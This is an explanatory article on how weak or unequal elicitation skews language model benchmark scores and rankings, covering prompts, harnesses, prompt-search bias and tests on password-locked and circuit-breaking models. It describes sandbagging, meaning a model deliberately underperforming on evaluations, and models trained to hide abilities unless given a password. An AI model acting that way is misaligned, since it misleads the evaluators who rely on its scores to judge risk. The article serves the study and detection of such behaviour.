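# How Weak or Unequal Elicitation Makes a New Language Model Benchmark Misjudge Capability

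## What a benchmark score depends on besides the model

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and government evaluators use them to judge whether a model could help someone do harm. The score depends on how people run the test as well as on the model, though many tend to treat it as a fact about the model alone. The wording of the instructions, the tools available, and how much text the model can write before answering can all affect it. *Elicitation* means everything people do after training to get a model's best performance on a task. Poor elicitation produces a score below what the model can achieve, and eliciting one model better than another can make their comparison misleading. Both problems tend to be worse when the benchmark or the model is new.

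### One question, asked three ways

Suppose a warehouse holds 4,837 boxes with 296 screws in each, and an evaluator wants a model to work out the number of screws.

If the evaluator demands only the final number, the model has to start writing the product immediately and can't write out partial results first. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models with and without long written reasoning, and all those without it did very poorly at multiplication and division. The ones that did better needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation (a token is a word or a piece of one).

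If prompted to reason step by step, the model can write that 4,837 × 300 is 1,451,100, that 4,837 × 4 is 19,348, and that the difference is 1,431,752. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) calls these written steps external working memory, since the model can read back its earlier results.

The evaluator can also give the model a code tool. The model then writes a line of Python and an interpreter runs it, so the multiplication is exact even if the model's own arithmetic is poor. The model still has to turn the question into the right program and use the tool for the hard part. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) describes models that work out the answer in words and run code only to confirm it, so the interpreter contributes no new calculation.

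So the same model can fail or pass the same question. How far this moves a whole benchmark depends on the tasks. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, ran three open models on five standard benchmarks, once with a demand for a direct answer and once with a request for step-by-step reasoning. In the direct condition Kurtulush cut the output off after 32 tokens on three of the benchmarks, 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, where the model has to write a short program. The step-by-step condition allowed 2,048. These are the percentages correct for two sizes of one model, Qwen-2.5:

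| Benchmark | 7B, direct | 7B, step by step | 32B, direct | 32B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 23.1 | 91.1 | 39.9 | 93.8 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 16.8 | 84.3 | 31.9 | 87.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.1 | 78.7 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 | 45.7 | 62.2 | 85.4 |

The larger model's GSM8K score more than doubles, while its MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores hardly move. That fits the arithmetic example, because each step in a school maths problem depends on the last, whereas a knowledge question mostly requires a fact. The models scored between 69% and 95% on MMLU and ARC-Challenge under the same 32-token cap, so they had enough space to write an answer down, and the cap mainly removed the working.

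The larger Qwen model's scores of 40% and 94% on school maths don't mean much without the conditions under which each was measured. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. They audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. For the rest, a reader can't tell which setting produced the scores.

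### The parts of a test

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. This definition leaves open other conditions that can affect the score, such as whether the model has a calculator. GSM8K's creators gave their own model one because they worried that arithmetic errors would interfere with a test of reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have preferred to handle arithmetic in the benchmark's scoring, because otherwise some evaluators will supply a calculator and others won't.

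The model comes in more than one version. A *base model* has only learned to continue text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. A *chat-tuned model* has had further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

The *prompt* is the text the model receives. It may include *few-shot examples*, which are solved sample questions that show the model the kind of answer the evaluator wants; a zero-shot prompt has none. Even simple benchmarks have no standard prompt. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular code libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Two of them include an instruction to think step by step and two don't, and they also differ in how much randomness they allow in the model's choice of words. When Epoch AI varied those settings for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average scores ran from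 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance could explain that spread. On a test like this, the wording of the prompt has fairly little effect on models that reason at length without being told to, though it had more effect on older models.

On longer tasks, the *harness* matters much more. A harness (often called a scaffold) is the software around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools, manages its memory and decides when the task ends. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

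A *token budget* limits how much text a model may read and write on one task. A tight budget can end an attempt halfway through, and the grader marks it wrong. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run on GPQA-Diamond, and some companies that host it allow fewer.

A benchmark score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Astra's success rate was 88.0% with one try per task and 99.2% with up to four. A user would get the second rate only if they could recognise the successful attempt. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) selects the best answers across 21 models and many attempts using an oracle, meaning a selector that already knows which answers are right. The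 resulting score is a ceiling on what selection might achieve for real users, who have no such oracle.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. It is the most contentious item on the list because it changes the model itself, and enough of it can teach the model an ability it didn't have before.

Finally, the score depends on the *grader*, the rule or program that marks the answers. It may check for an exact match (as 81.3% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues did, at least in part), run the model's code against tests, or ask a second language model to judge the answer.

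A score averaged over many benchmarks still depends on these factors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests into a single capability scale, lists the prompt, the harness and the amount of compute among the limitations that the scale inherits.

### The elicitation gap

The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models, lists elicitation techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They range from better prompts and tools to setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. The same page cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

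The *reachable score* is the best score a model can get on a benchmark with a stated amount of elicitation effort and a stated computing budget. The limits are necessary because one can always try harder, so a model's "best score" has no meaning without them. The *elicitation gap* is the reachable score minus the measured score. *Under-elicitation* means testing a model in a way that leaves a large gap.

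A case from July 2026 shows how much the harness can affect a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, and its maker, ARC Prize, ran models on it through a deliberately generic harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's researchers were puzzled by the low scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had beaten other video games. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew past 175,000 characters. The researchers kept the reasoning and had long histories summarised instead of cut. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

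The elicitation gap in the first test was thus at least 25 points. It may have been larger, because nobody knows whether 38.3% was the most the model could reach. In general, even a run that shows the gap was large cannot show that it has closed. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on the score a model will achieve. A measured score can serve as that bound only if we assume that nobody will elicit the model much better.

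OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, also shows that the harness affects the score. On games that are not public, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The size of this gap depends on the reasoning effort setting. Across settings, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a weak harness by adding a fixed number of points to the score.

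The standard harness suits ARC Prize's purpose, which is to compare models when all of them get the same minimal interface and must decide for themselves what to keep in their notes. Astra's 62.7% is a sound measure of its performance under those conditions, but reading it as the limit of what Astra can do is a mistake.

### Two different errors

When under-elicitation affects every model in a test, the absolute scores are too low, and readers conclude that a task is beyond current systems when those systems would solve it with a better setup. The order of the models might still be right, but a safety evaluator who has to decide whether any model has crossed a danger threshold needs accurate absolute scores.

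Under-elicitation can also affect some models more than others, which makes comparisons between them misleading. OpenAI's launch table for Astra listed the model's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote saying that Astra had run in OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. The two scores were widely repeated without the footnote, including in TNW's own coverage. Astra still leads by 55 points when both models run in the standard harness, but some 37 points of the 92-point lead in the table came from the change of harness.

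Changing only the elicitation can also change which of two models scores higher, which is called a *rank reversal*. In the HumanEval row of the table above, the smaller Qwen model beats the larger one by 12 points when both answer directly and loses by 40 when both reason step by step. HumanEval has only 164 problems and the error ranges of the two direct scores overlap, so the smaller model's lead may be partly luck, but luck does not explain its 40-point deficit. Both models got the same instructions and the same token cap in each condition, so identical settings evidently did not make the test fair. If each model gets whichever condition suits it better, the larger one leads by 85.4% to 74.4%. *Matched elicitation* means testing models so that differences in elicitation do not explain differences in score, and it may require different settings for different models. The next section gives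 a formula for both errors.

### Why new benchmarks and new models are more exposed

Benchmark developers write prompts and tools while watching how the available models handle them, and they fix whatever those models have trouble with. A model released six months later may have trouble with something else, but by then the prompt is part of the official test.

A new benchmark also has no strong published attempt to compare against. An evaluator who sets up a well-known test can check the setup by reproducing known scores, which Epoch AI describes as a routine and laborious part of the work. On a new test, an evaluator who sees a score of 8% can't tell from the score alone whether the benchmark is hard or the harness is broken. OpenAI's researchers became suspicious because they knew what Sol could do elsewhere. An outside evaluator with one low score and no such knowledge might well have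 published it. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have uncovered hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release, so early scores can stay wrong for a while.

New models are harder to test correctly because each may expect a particular message format or way of keeping its memory. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-percentage-point difference between its own interface and the common one that most evaluators use on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers. That is the developer's own figure, but Epoch AI also found that hosting companies were noticeably worse at serving GLM-4.6, which was then recent, than the established Qwen3. Such bugs get fixed over the following weeks or months, but evaluators want to test a model in its first days, so the scores that attract the most attention come from when the setup is least reliable.

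### Other reasons a score can be wrong

If the test questions were in the training data, the model's score rises because it may recall answers it could not have worked out. Kurtulush allows for this in the ARC-Challenge scores above, some of which reach 95% without any written reasoning.

Faulty grading can raise or lower a score, because the error arises after the model has answered. An earlier version of Kurtulush's study had two such faults, and when the answers were extracted correctly, the expected harm from step-by-step reasoning on MMLU and ARC-Challenge did not appear. Grading faults can be hard to distinguish from poor elicitation. If a model gives the right answer in the wrong format, the cause may be a grader that is too strict or a prompt that never explained the format.

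A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The score is then too low, as it is with weak elicitation. But the prompt and tools may already have been good, and improving them may not help if the model keeps holding back.

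## How unequal elicitation distorts scores and rankings

Since the elicitation gap is the reachable score minus the measured score, and leaving luck aside for the moment,

measured score = reachable score − gap

Subtracting one model's equation from another's gives

measured difference = difference in reachable scores − difference in gaps

Suppose an evaluator compares an old model with a new one. The evaluator has worked with the old model for a year, and the harness suits it. The new model expects a different message format and loses many points because of the mismatch.

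| | Reachable score | Gap | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| New model | 70 | 18 | 52 |

The new model is 10 points better, but its elicitation gap is 15 points larger, so it scores 5 points lower. It would rank below the other model whenever its gap was more than 10 points larger.

Now suppose the evaluator has decided that a model scoring 65 or more is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. The new model can reach 70, but because it measured only 52, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it doesn't need them. Any gap of more than 5 points between the new model's measured score and the 70 it can reach would cause this mistake, regardless of the old model's gap.

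If matched elicitation left both models with 10-point gaps, they would score 50 and 60. The ranking and the 10-point lead would be right because the gaps cancel, but both scores would be too low, and the new model would still appear to be under the threshold.

Better elicitation can also make a comparison worse if only one model gets it. Suppose an old and a new model score 42 and 52, each 18 points below its true capability, so they are ranked correctly. The evaluator then spends a week improving the harness for the old model and cuts its gap to 3 points. The old model's score rises to 57, which is more accurate but wrongly places it above the new model.

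In a real test the evaluator sees only the scores of 57 and 52. The scores could be the same if both gaps were zero and the old model really were better, so the evaluator can't use the formula to correct a score without outside evidence about the gaps.

### Why more questions do not help

When evaluators report the uncertainty in a score, they usually mean sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. If each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. The 95% interval is p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

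For the new model's 52%, this comes to ±4.9 points with 400 questions and ±1.5 points with 4,000. The reachable score of 70% is far outside both intervals. The extra 3,600 questions went through the same unsuitable harness, so the model scored just as low on them on average.

The extra questions also make the false ranking look more reliable. By Miller's formula for two separate scores, the weaker old model's 5-point lead has a margin of ±6.9 points with 400 questions, so a careful evaluator would call it a tie. With 4,000 questions the margin is ±2.2, and the lead is statistically significant. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which narrows the margin when they tend to fail the same questions. That is good advice, but here it makes the false lead significant with fewer questions. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, 400 questions are just enough.

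Sampling error also matters. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, re-analyses a public comparison and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard are not statistically significant. Miller calculates that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 970 questions to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time. Adding questions, or asking each one several times and averaging the results, reduces only the random part of the error. A confidence interval covers the variation expected if the evaluator drew new questions and ran them in the same way, so it does not account for errors caused by weak elicitation.

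Evaluators commonly reduce noise in a benchmark score by lowering the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words. This makes its answers more repeatable, but it can also change the expected score. In one of Miller's examples, with true/false questions, lowering the temperature raises the expected score from 67% to 75%. Changing the temperature changes how the model is elicited, and Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at the new setting.

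### How searching for a good prompt makes scores too high

An evaluator who worries about the gap will try more prompts, which can produce the opposite error, a score that is too high. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of ten prompts, and the evaluator tests each prompt on 100 questions. The standard error is 5 points, so some prompts will score above 50% by luck. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, or about 57.7%. The evaluator would report a gain of nearly 8 points from better prompting when there was none.

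Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The excess comes from choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data. On fresh questions, the winning prompt's expected score is 50% again. This differs from training on the test questions because, as *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out, the model's parameters stay fixed.

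Real prompts differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of that part. Let h² be the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between the candidates. On fresh data, the winner keeps on average a fraction h² of its lead over the average candidate. If the ten prompts' true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the spread due to luck, then h² is one half. The winner scores about 60.9% during the search and about 55.4% on fresh questions, so it is better than the average prompt, but by only half as much as the search suggested.

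The 57.7% is an extreme case because it assumes that the prompts' scores are independent. Ten prompts tested on the same 100 questions tend to fail on the same ones, so their scores move together and choosing the best prompt inflates the score less. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied real prompt searches in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using eleven open models on maths and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. On the questions used to select it, the best prompt scored on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and the search method.

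Those figures probably overstate the effect of luck. The reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and a prompt that scores ten points higher than another gets only about a tenth more weight. Some of the difference therefore arises because the best prompt is better than the average one. The same tables also give scores for prompts that Zhang and colleagues chose on half of the questions and tested on the other half, averaged over ten random splits. Against this closer comparison, the excess is only 0.7 to 0.9 points. It can be larger elsewhere. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) reports that automatically optimised prompts often scored 5% to 20% higher on the questions used in the search than on test questions.

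The winner's curse can also distort a ranking, because the excess grows with the number of prompts tried. If a developer tries ten prompts on its own model and one on a rival's, and both models have a true accuracy of 50%, the developer's model will lead by 7.7 points on average under the assumptions above.

Holding back fresh questions for the final score makes that score less precise. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the government evaluators in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests as a starting point using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20–30% for the final score. On a benchmark of 400 questions, that leaves 80 to 120 for the final score, and the margin of error around a score of 52% grows from ±4.9 points to between ±8.9 and ±10.9. A small new benchmark may have too few questions to split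 this way.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the final number should estimate the average score, on fresh questions, of the prompts that a given search method returns with a given budget. This is a practical version of the reachable score because it ties "best" to a stated amount of effort and doesn't depend on the luck of one search.

### Choosing the best answer with hindsight

*The Capability Frontier* tries to correct for both errors together. The study covers 21 models on 16 benchmarks in programming, reasoning, medicine and other areas, and each model answers every question ten times at the provider's default settings. It starts from the premise that an ordinary benchmark score understates what is possible, because the score is based on one answer from one model when another model or another attempt might have succeeded.

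Picking the best model for each question fixes that but introduces the winner's curse. A model that gets a question right nine times out of ten may have been lucky, and with 21 models to choose from, at least one usually has been. In the paper's simplified derivation, the overestimate is about σ√(2 log L / G), where σ is the spread of a model's results on a question, L is the number of models and G is the number of answers from each. It therefore grows with the number of models and shrinks as each model gives more answers.

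The researchers remove the excess in two ways. They calculate the score for different numbers of answers per model, fit a curve, and estimate the score it would approach with unlimited answers. They also build a statistical model in which each question has a topic and a difficulty, and each language model has an aptitude for each topic. They use it to estimate every language model's chance of success on every question, then pick the highest estimated chance instead of the highest observed success rate, which luck can inflate.

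The correction is small on most benchmarks. It lowers the average from 89.4% to 88.8%, but the score on BigCodeBench, a programming test, falls from 53.6% to 49.1%. Curve fitting is the least reliable part of the method, because the paper's simulations suggest that the excess follows a predictable curve only with about 50 or more answers per question, and the study had ten. The researchers used a more flexible curve to compensate and checked it against the statistical model.

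These are the results, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Selection | Score | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | |
| Best model for each question | 88.8% | 54% |
| Best of one answer from every model | 91.7% | 66% |
| Best of ten answers from every model | 95.2% | 82% |

The last row is the source of the paper's easily misread subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*. The 82% is an average of the percentage reductions in errors on each benchmark, so benchmarks that the models had almost solved can affect it heavily. In the 54% average, for example, a fall in the error rate from 2.6% to 0.5% on a Python test counts as an 80% reduction, while a fall from 59% to 51% on Terminal-Bench counts as 14%. Averaging the scores first gives reductions of 36% instead of 54% and 73% instead of 82%. The abstract also describes the comparison as being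 at matched cost, but in the paper's cost table the ten-answer version averages $9.34 per question, against $0.17 for the best single model.

The last two rows show scores that a user could reach with a judge who makes no mistakes and costs nothing. Someone who wants a program that passes a known set of tests has something close to such a judge, and so does an attacker who can test whether an exploit works. One success in many attempts is enough for them, so a safety evaluator should count it.

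With multiple-choice questions, the hindsight score is close to meaningless. The paper reports a hindsight score of 100% on GPQA Diamond, using one answer from each of the 21 models. But 21 random guesses among four options would include the right answer on about 99.8% of the questions, so guessing would get nearly the same hindsight score as the models.

Reaching the 88.8% in the second row doesn't require a judge, but it does require knowing in advance which model has the best chance on each question, and real systems that route questions to models have to guess this. The paper acknowledges that its frontier is not a deployment strategy, so the introduction's claim that the gains are achievable today with straightforward methods seems too strong. The scores also come from a pool of models, each run at default settings, so none of these percentages measures any single model's elicitation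 gap.

### Three meanings of "matched"

People who want a fair comparison tend to agree that elicitation should be matched, but "matched" can mean that every model gets the same settings, gets the same effort and budget, or runs at its best.

Testing every model with the same settings shows which does better in one particular setup, which is what a company needs to know if it wants to swap the model inside a finished product. It also takes little work, and outsiders can check it easily. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) explains that the maintainers of an open collection of tests chose this approach for consistency, but acknowledges that a shared prompt may happen to favour some models. The approach fails when that happens, and identical settings could easily produce the gaps of 3 and 18 points in the worked example.

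Sometimes evaluators can't give two models identical settings. Many models now have a reasoning effort setting with levels such as "low" and "high", but *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) notes that these names mean different things for different models. Two models that both run on "high" may do very different amounts of reasoning.

Giving each model the same effort and budget, while letting the settings differ, shows what each delivers for the same investment. This suits a buyer with a fixed amount to spend, but it is hard to decide what to count. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) compares two automatic methods for improving prompts, and on one benchmark gives both the same number of calls to the model. One method still generated about 70 million characters of candidate text and the other about 46 million, and the gap might have been different again in money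 or staff hours. A new model is also at a disadvantage, because a week of work on each model leaves out the year the evaluator has already spent learning how to handle the old one.

The result can also depend on how large the equal budget is. A research note, *metrics of model ability* (2026), describes each model by a curve of its score against spending. A single score is good enough if the curves are nearly flat beyond a reasonable budget, but not if they are still rising. For example, one model might lead another by 50% to 40% at a dollar per task but trail it by 55% to 70% at ten dollars. An evaluator who tested both models at only one of those budgets would miss the reversal.

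Running each model at its best shows what the models can do. The international network's guide says this may require different prompts for different models, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what it could do with a suitable one. But the models' best settings may use very different amounts of computing. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a test of whether models can tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses, ranks each model at its best reasoning level. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 offer four levels and Gemini 3.1 Pro offers only the first three, so the paper warns that a gap in the ranking may partly reflect effort. It also reports the scores at each level, and finds that the leader's advantage over Gemini does not come from the extra level.

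In the worked example, the old model beats the new one 57 to 52 when both use the same settings, but loses 60 to 70 when each runs at its best. Both results are correct, and the same-settings ranking becomes an error only when someone takes it to show which model scores higher at its best.

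## Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities

Nobody knows the highest score an ordinary model could reach, so nobody can measure its whole elicitation gap. This also makes elicitation methods hard to judge, because an 8-point rise from a better prompt could be the whole gap or a small part of it.

Some researchers deliberately hide an ability by training a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. They can use the password to measure what the model can do, and then test how much of that an evaluator would find without it.

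### How to lock a model

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. For their programming test, they used Deepseek-7B-Coder, a capable open model, and Pythia-1B, a much smaller one. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B until it at least attempted the problems, though its answers stayed poor. Then they trained a copy of the Deepseek model to give good solutions when the prompt contained the password and to imitate Pythia's poor ones when it didn't. The finished model programs well with the password and badly without it.

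The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the other prompts contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model could not learn to treat just any odd sentence as the password.

The test then needs three scores on fresh problems: with the password, without it, and without it after someone has tried to elicit the ability. From these,

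share recovered = (score after elicitation − score before) / (score with password − score before)

If a locked model solves 60% of the problems with the password and 10% without, its elicitation gap is 50 points. A method that raises its score without the password to 50% has recovered 80% of the hidden performance. The score with the password serves as an estimate of what the model can reach, though more training could push the model past it. For ordinary models, no estimate this good is available.

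### What fine-tuning recovered

Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models on programming problems, competition maths, critiques of faulty code, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, mostly written by GPT-4, without using the password. On tasks that require long written answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. When they used one demonstration, they trained the model on it between 256 and 1,024 times. They chose the best of three training lengths by test score, which may have raised the results slightly.

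MMLU needed a few hundred examples, probably because each answer is a single letter. The right choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, whereas a whole program shows the model much more about how to answer.

The model also recovered abilities on problems outside the training examples. After 512 demonstrations from one branch of maths, it did as well on the other branches as if it had trained on all of them. Programming demonstrations helped unlock maths and vice versa, even when each had its own password. On MMLU, the transfer varied by subject. This transfer could help a safety evaluator who has no expert demonstrations of a dangerous task but has plenty for a related harmless one.

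A later test, however, suggests that the demonstrations may need to come from a task on which the model is underperforming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, locked versions of a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. One correct demonstration of the evaluation task fully elicited every locked model, but training on other tasks, where the models were not underperforming, did not work.

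Often an evaluator has no good demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program against tests. Greenblatt and colleagues tried reinforcement learning for this case. In one version, they had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. That recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and critiques. It worked much less well on maths, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at maths that few of the sampled answers were correct. When they locked a model to produce random text, reinforcement learning had no good answers to reinforce.

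Fine-tuning on demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, left the locked models better than Llama-7B but often far below their score with the password, however many demonstrations they got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 safety evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem would be worst for a model whose hidden ability exceeds that of any human or model available to provide demonstrations.

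### A more resistant lock

A password lock mainly changes what the model writes. *The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) tried to make the hidden ability harder to elicit by adding circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activity to differ as well when the password is missing.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, re-tested both kinds of lock on two versions of a Mistral model. They compared several methods:

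- Few-shot prompting puts five solved questions in the prompt.
- Prefilling writes the start of the model's reply for it, with a phrase that commits it to giving the correct answer.
- Noise injection makes small random changes to all the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in the hope of damaging the lock before the ability.
- Fine-tuning can change all the parameters, or leave them alone and train a small add-on called LoRA.
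- The researchers' own method trains only certain *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information between words. It picks those whose activity seems most affected by the lock.

These are the percentages of correct answers without the password:

| Method | Password lock, base model | Password lock, chat-tuned | Circuit-breaking lock, base model | Circuit-breaking lock, chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
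| Prefilling | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Few-shot prompting | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Noise injection | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning, all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Training selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Few-shot prompting recovered almost nothing from the circuit-broken models, which scored close to the roughly 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. It did well on the password-locked models, where ordinary fine-tuning did badly. Prefilling gave the best score of any method on one circuit-broken model but did no better than guessing on the other. An evaluator who relied on any one of these methods, except possibly training selected heads, would have badly underestimated at least one model. The comparison leaves out the scores with the password, so readers can rank the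 methods but can't tell how much of the gap remained.

Greenblatt and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on a small number of examples had the most trouble with multiple-choice questions, so its poor results here don't necessarily contradict theirs. Their MMLU lock resisted few-shot prompting better because they had trained it with a solved question in the prompt. The best elicitation method evidently depends on how the ability was hidden, which an evaluator of a real model wouldn't know.

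Niyigaba and colleagues also instructed unmodified models to answer badly. Mistral-24B then scored 24% on MMLU and Qwen3-32B scored 27%. Few-shot prompting raised Qwen to 73% but lowered Mistral to 16%, so the same elicitation method gave Qwen a 57-point lead. When the researchers trained selected heads, the two models scored 70% and 71%. With the best tested method for each model, Qwen leads by only about 5 points, so most of the 57-point lead came from using a prompt that improved Qwen's score and hurt Mistral's.

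Full fine-tuning was also erratic with only four demonstrations. Qwen averaged 64% on MMLU across five runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. An evaluator who fine-tuned the model only once could easily have got a misleading result.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

All this evidence favours fine-tuning as an elicitation method, at least with good demonstrations. But people also use fine-tuning on correct answers to teach models new things. If a model fails a test, trains on a thousand solutions and then passes, it may not have had the ability before training. The same doubt applies to train-before-test comparisons, which fine-tune every model on the same data before testing.

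The distinction between a hidden ability and a missing one matters because anyone who finds the right prompt can use a hidden ability, whereas teaching a model a new one takes data, skill and computing power. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the ability. By this definition, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French like a professional, but not to paste a French dictionary into the prompt.

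One control is to train on very few examples. A single worked solution can't contain a whole school maths syllabus, so if training on one greatly improves a model's results on new problems, the model probably had most of the ability it needed already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why one example can have such a large effect. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example shows which kind of reply the evaluator wants, and the model can already produce it.

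They also propose a way to measure how much a model learned from its training. Before the model trains on an example, record its loss, which is how badly it predicted the right answer. A loss of 3 bits means that it gave the right answer a probability of one in eight. After training on n examples,

excess description length = sum of the recorded losses − n × average loss on new test questions

Suppose a model has losses of 3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 bits on four examples and ends with a test loss of 0.4. The losses sum to 4.3 bits, and subtracting 4 × 0.4 shows that the model absorbed 2.7 bits. The first example accounts for 2.6 of them, as one would expect when training reveals an ability the model already had. Suppose another model starts and ends at the same losses but improves steadily over 100 examples, with an average loss of 1.7 bits. It absorbed 170 − 40 = 130 bits, nearly 50 times as much,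 to reach the same performance, which looks more like teaching the model a new ability.

Training a model on random answers provides a check on the measure. The model may memorise those answers, but it gets no better on new questions, so the expected result is zero. The measure depends on the training procedure, so it can only compare models trained in the same way.

This account rests on simplified mathematical examples, but *Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested the idea on models of several families and sizes. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. It also reports controlled experiments that linked this difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

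A quick early gain can still mislead because, as Donoway and colleagues note, models learn to format an answer faster than they learn to find it. A model that starts writing "The answer is 12" may suddenly satisfy a strict grader even though its maths hasn't improved. That is a real elicitation gain on the benchmark, but it doesn't show that the model had a harder, hidden ability. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself when measuring what the model learned.

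### Training only a few parameters

Another control limits how much the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 study, trained only randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training a few thousand to a few tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

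If each parameter is 16 bits, a hundred of them hold 200 bytes, about as much as one long sentence. That is far too little to store a new subject, though it could be enough to switch the model into a way of answering that it has already learned. The 95% figure is weaker evidence of existing ability, since tens of thousands of parameters can hold much more. The study also measures recovery against a fully fine-tuned model and has no password to show what the original could do, so some of the last few points may be new learning.

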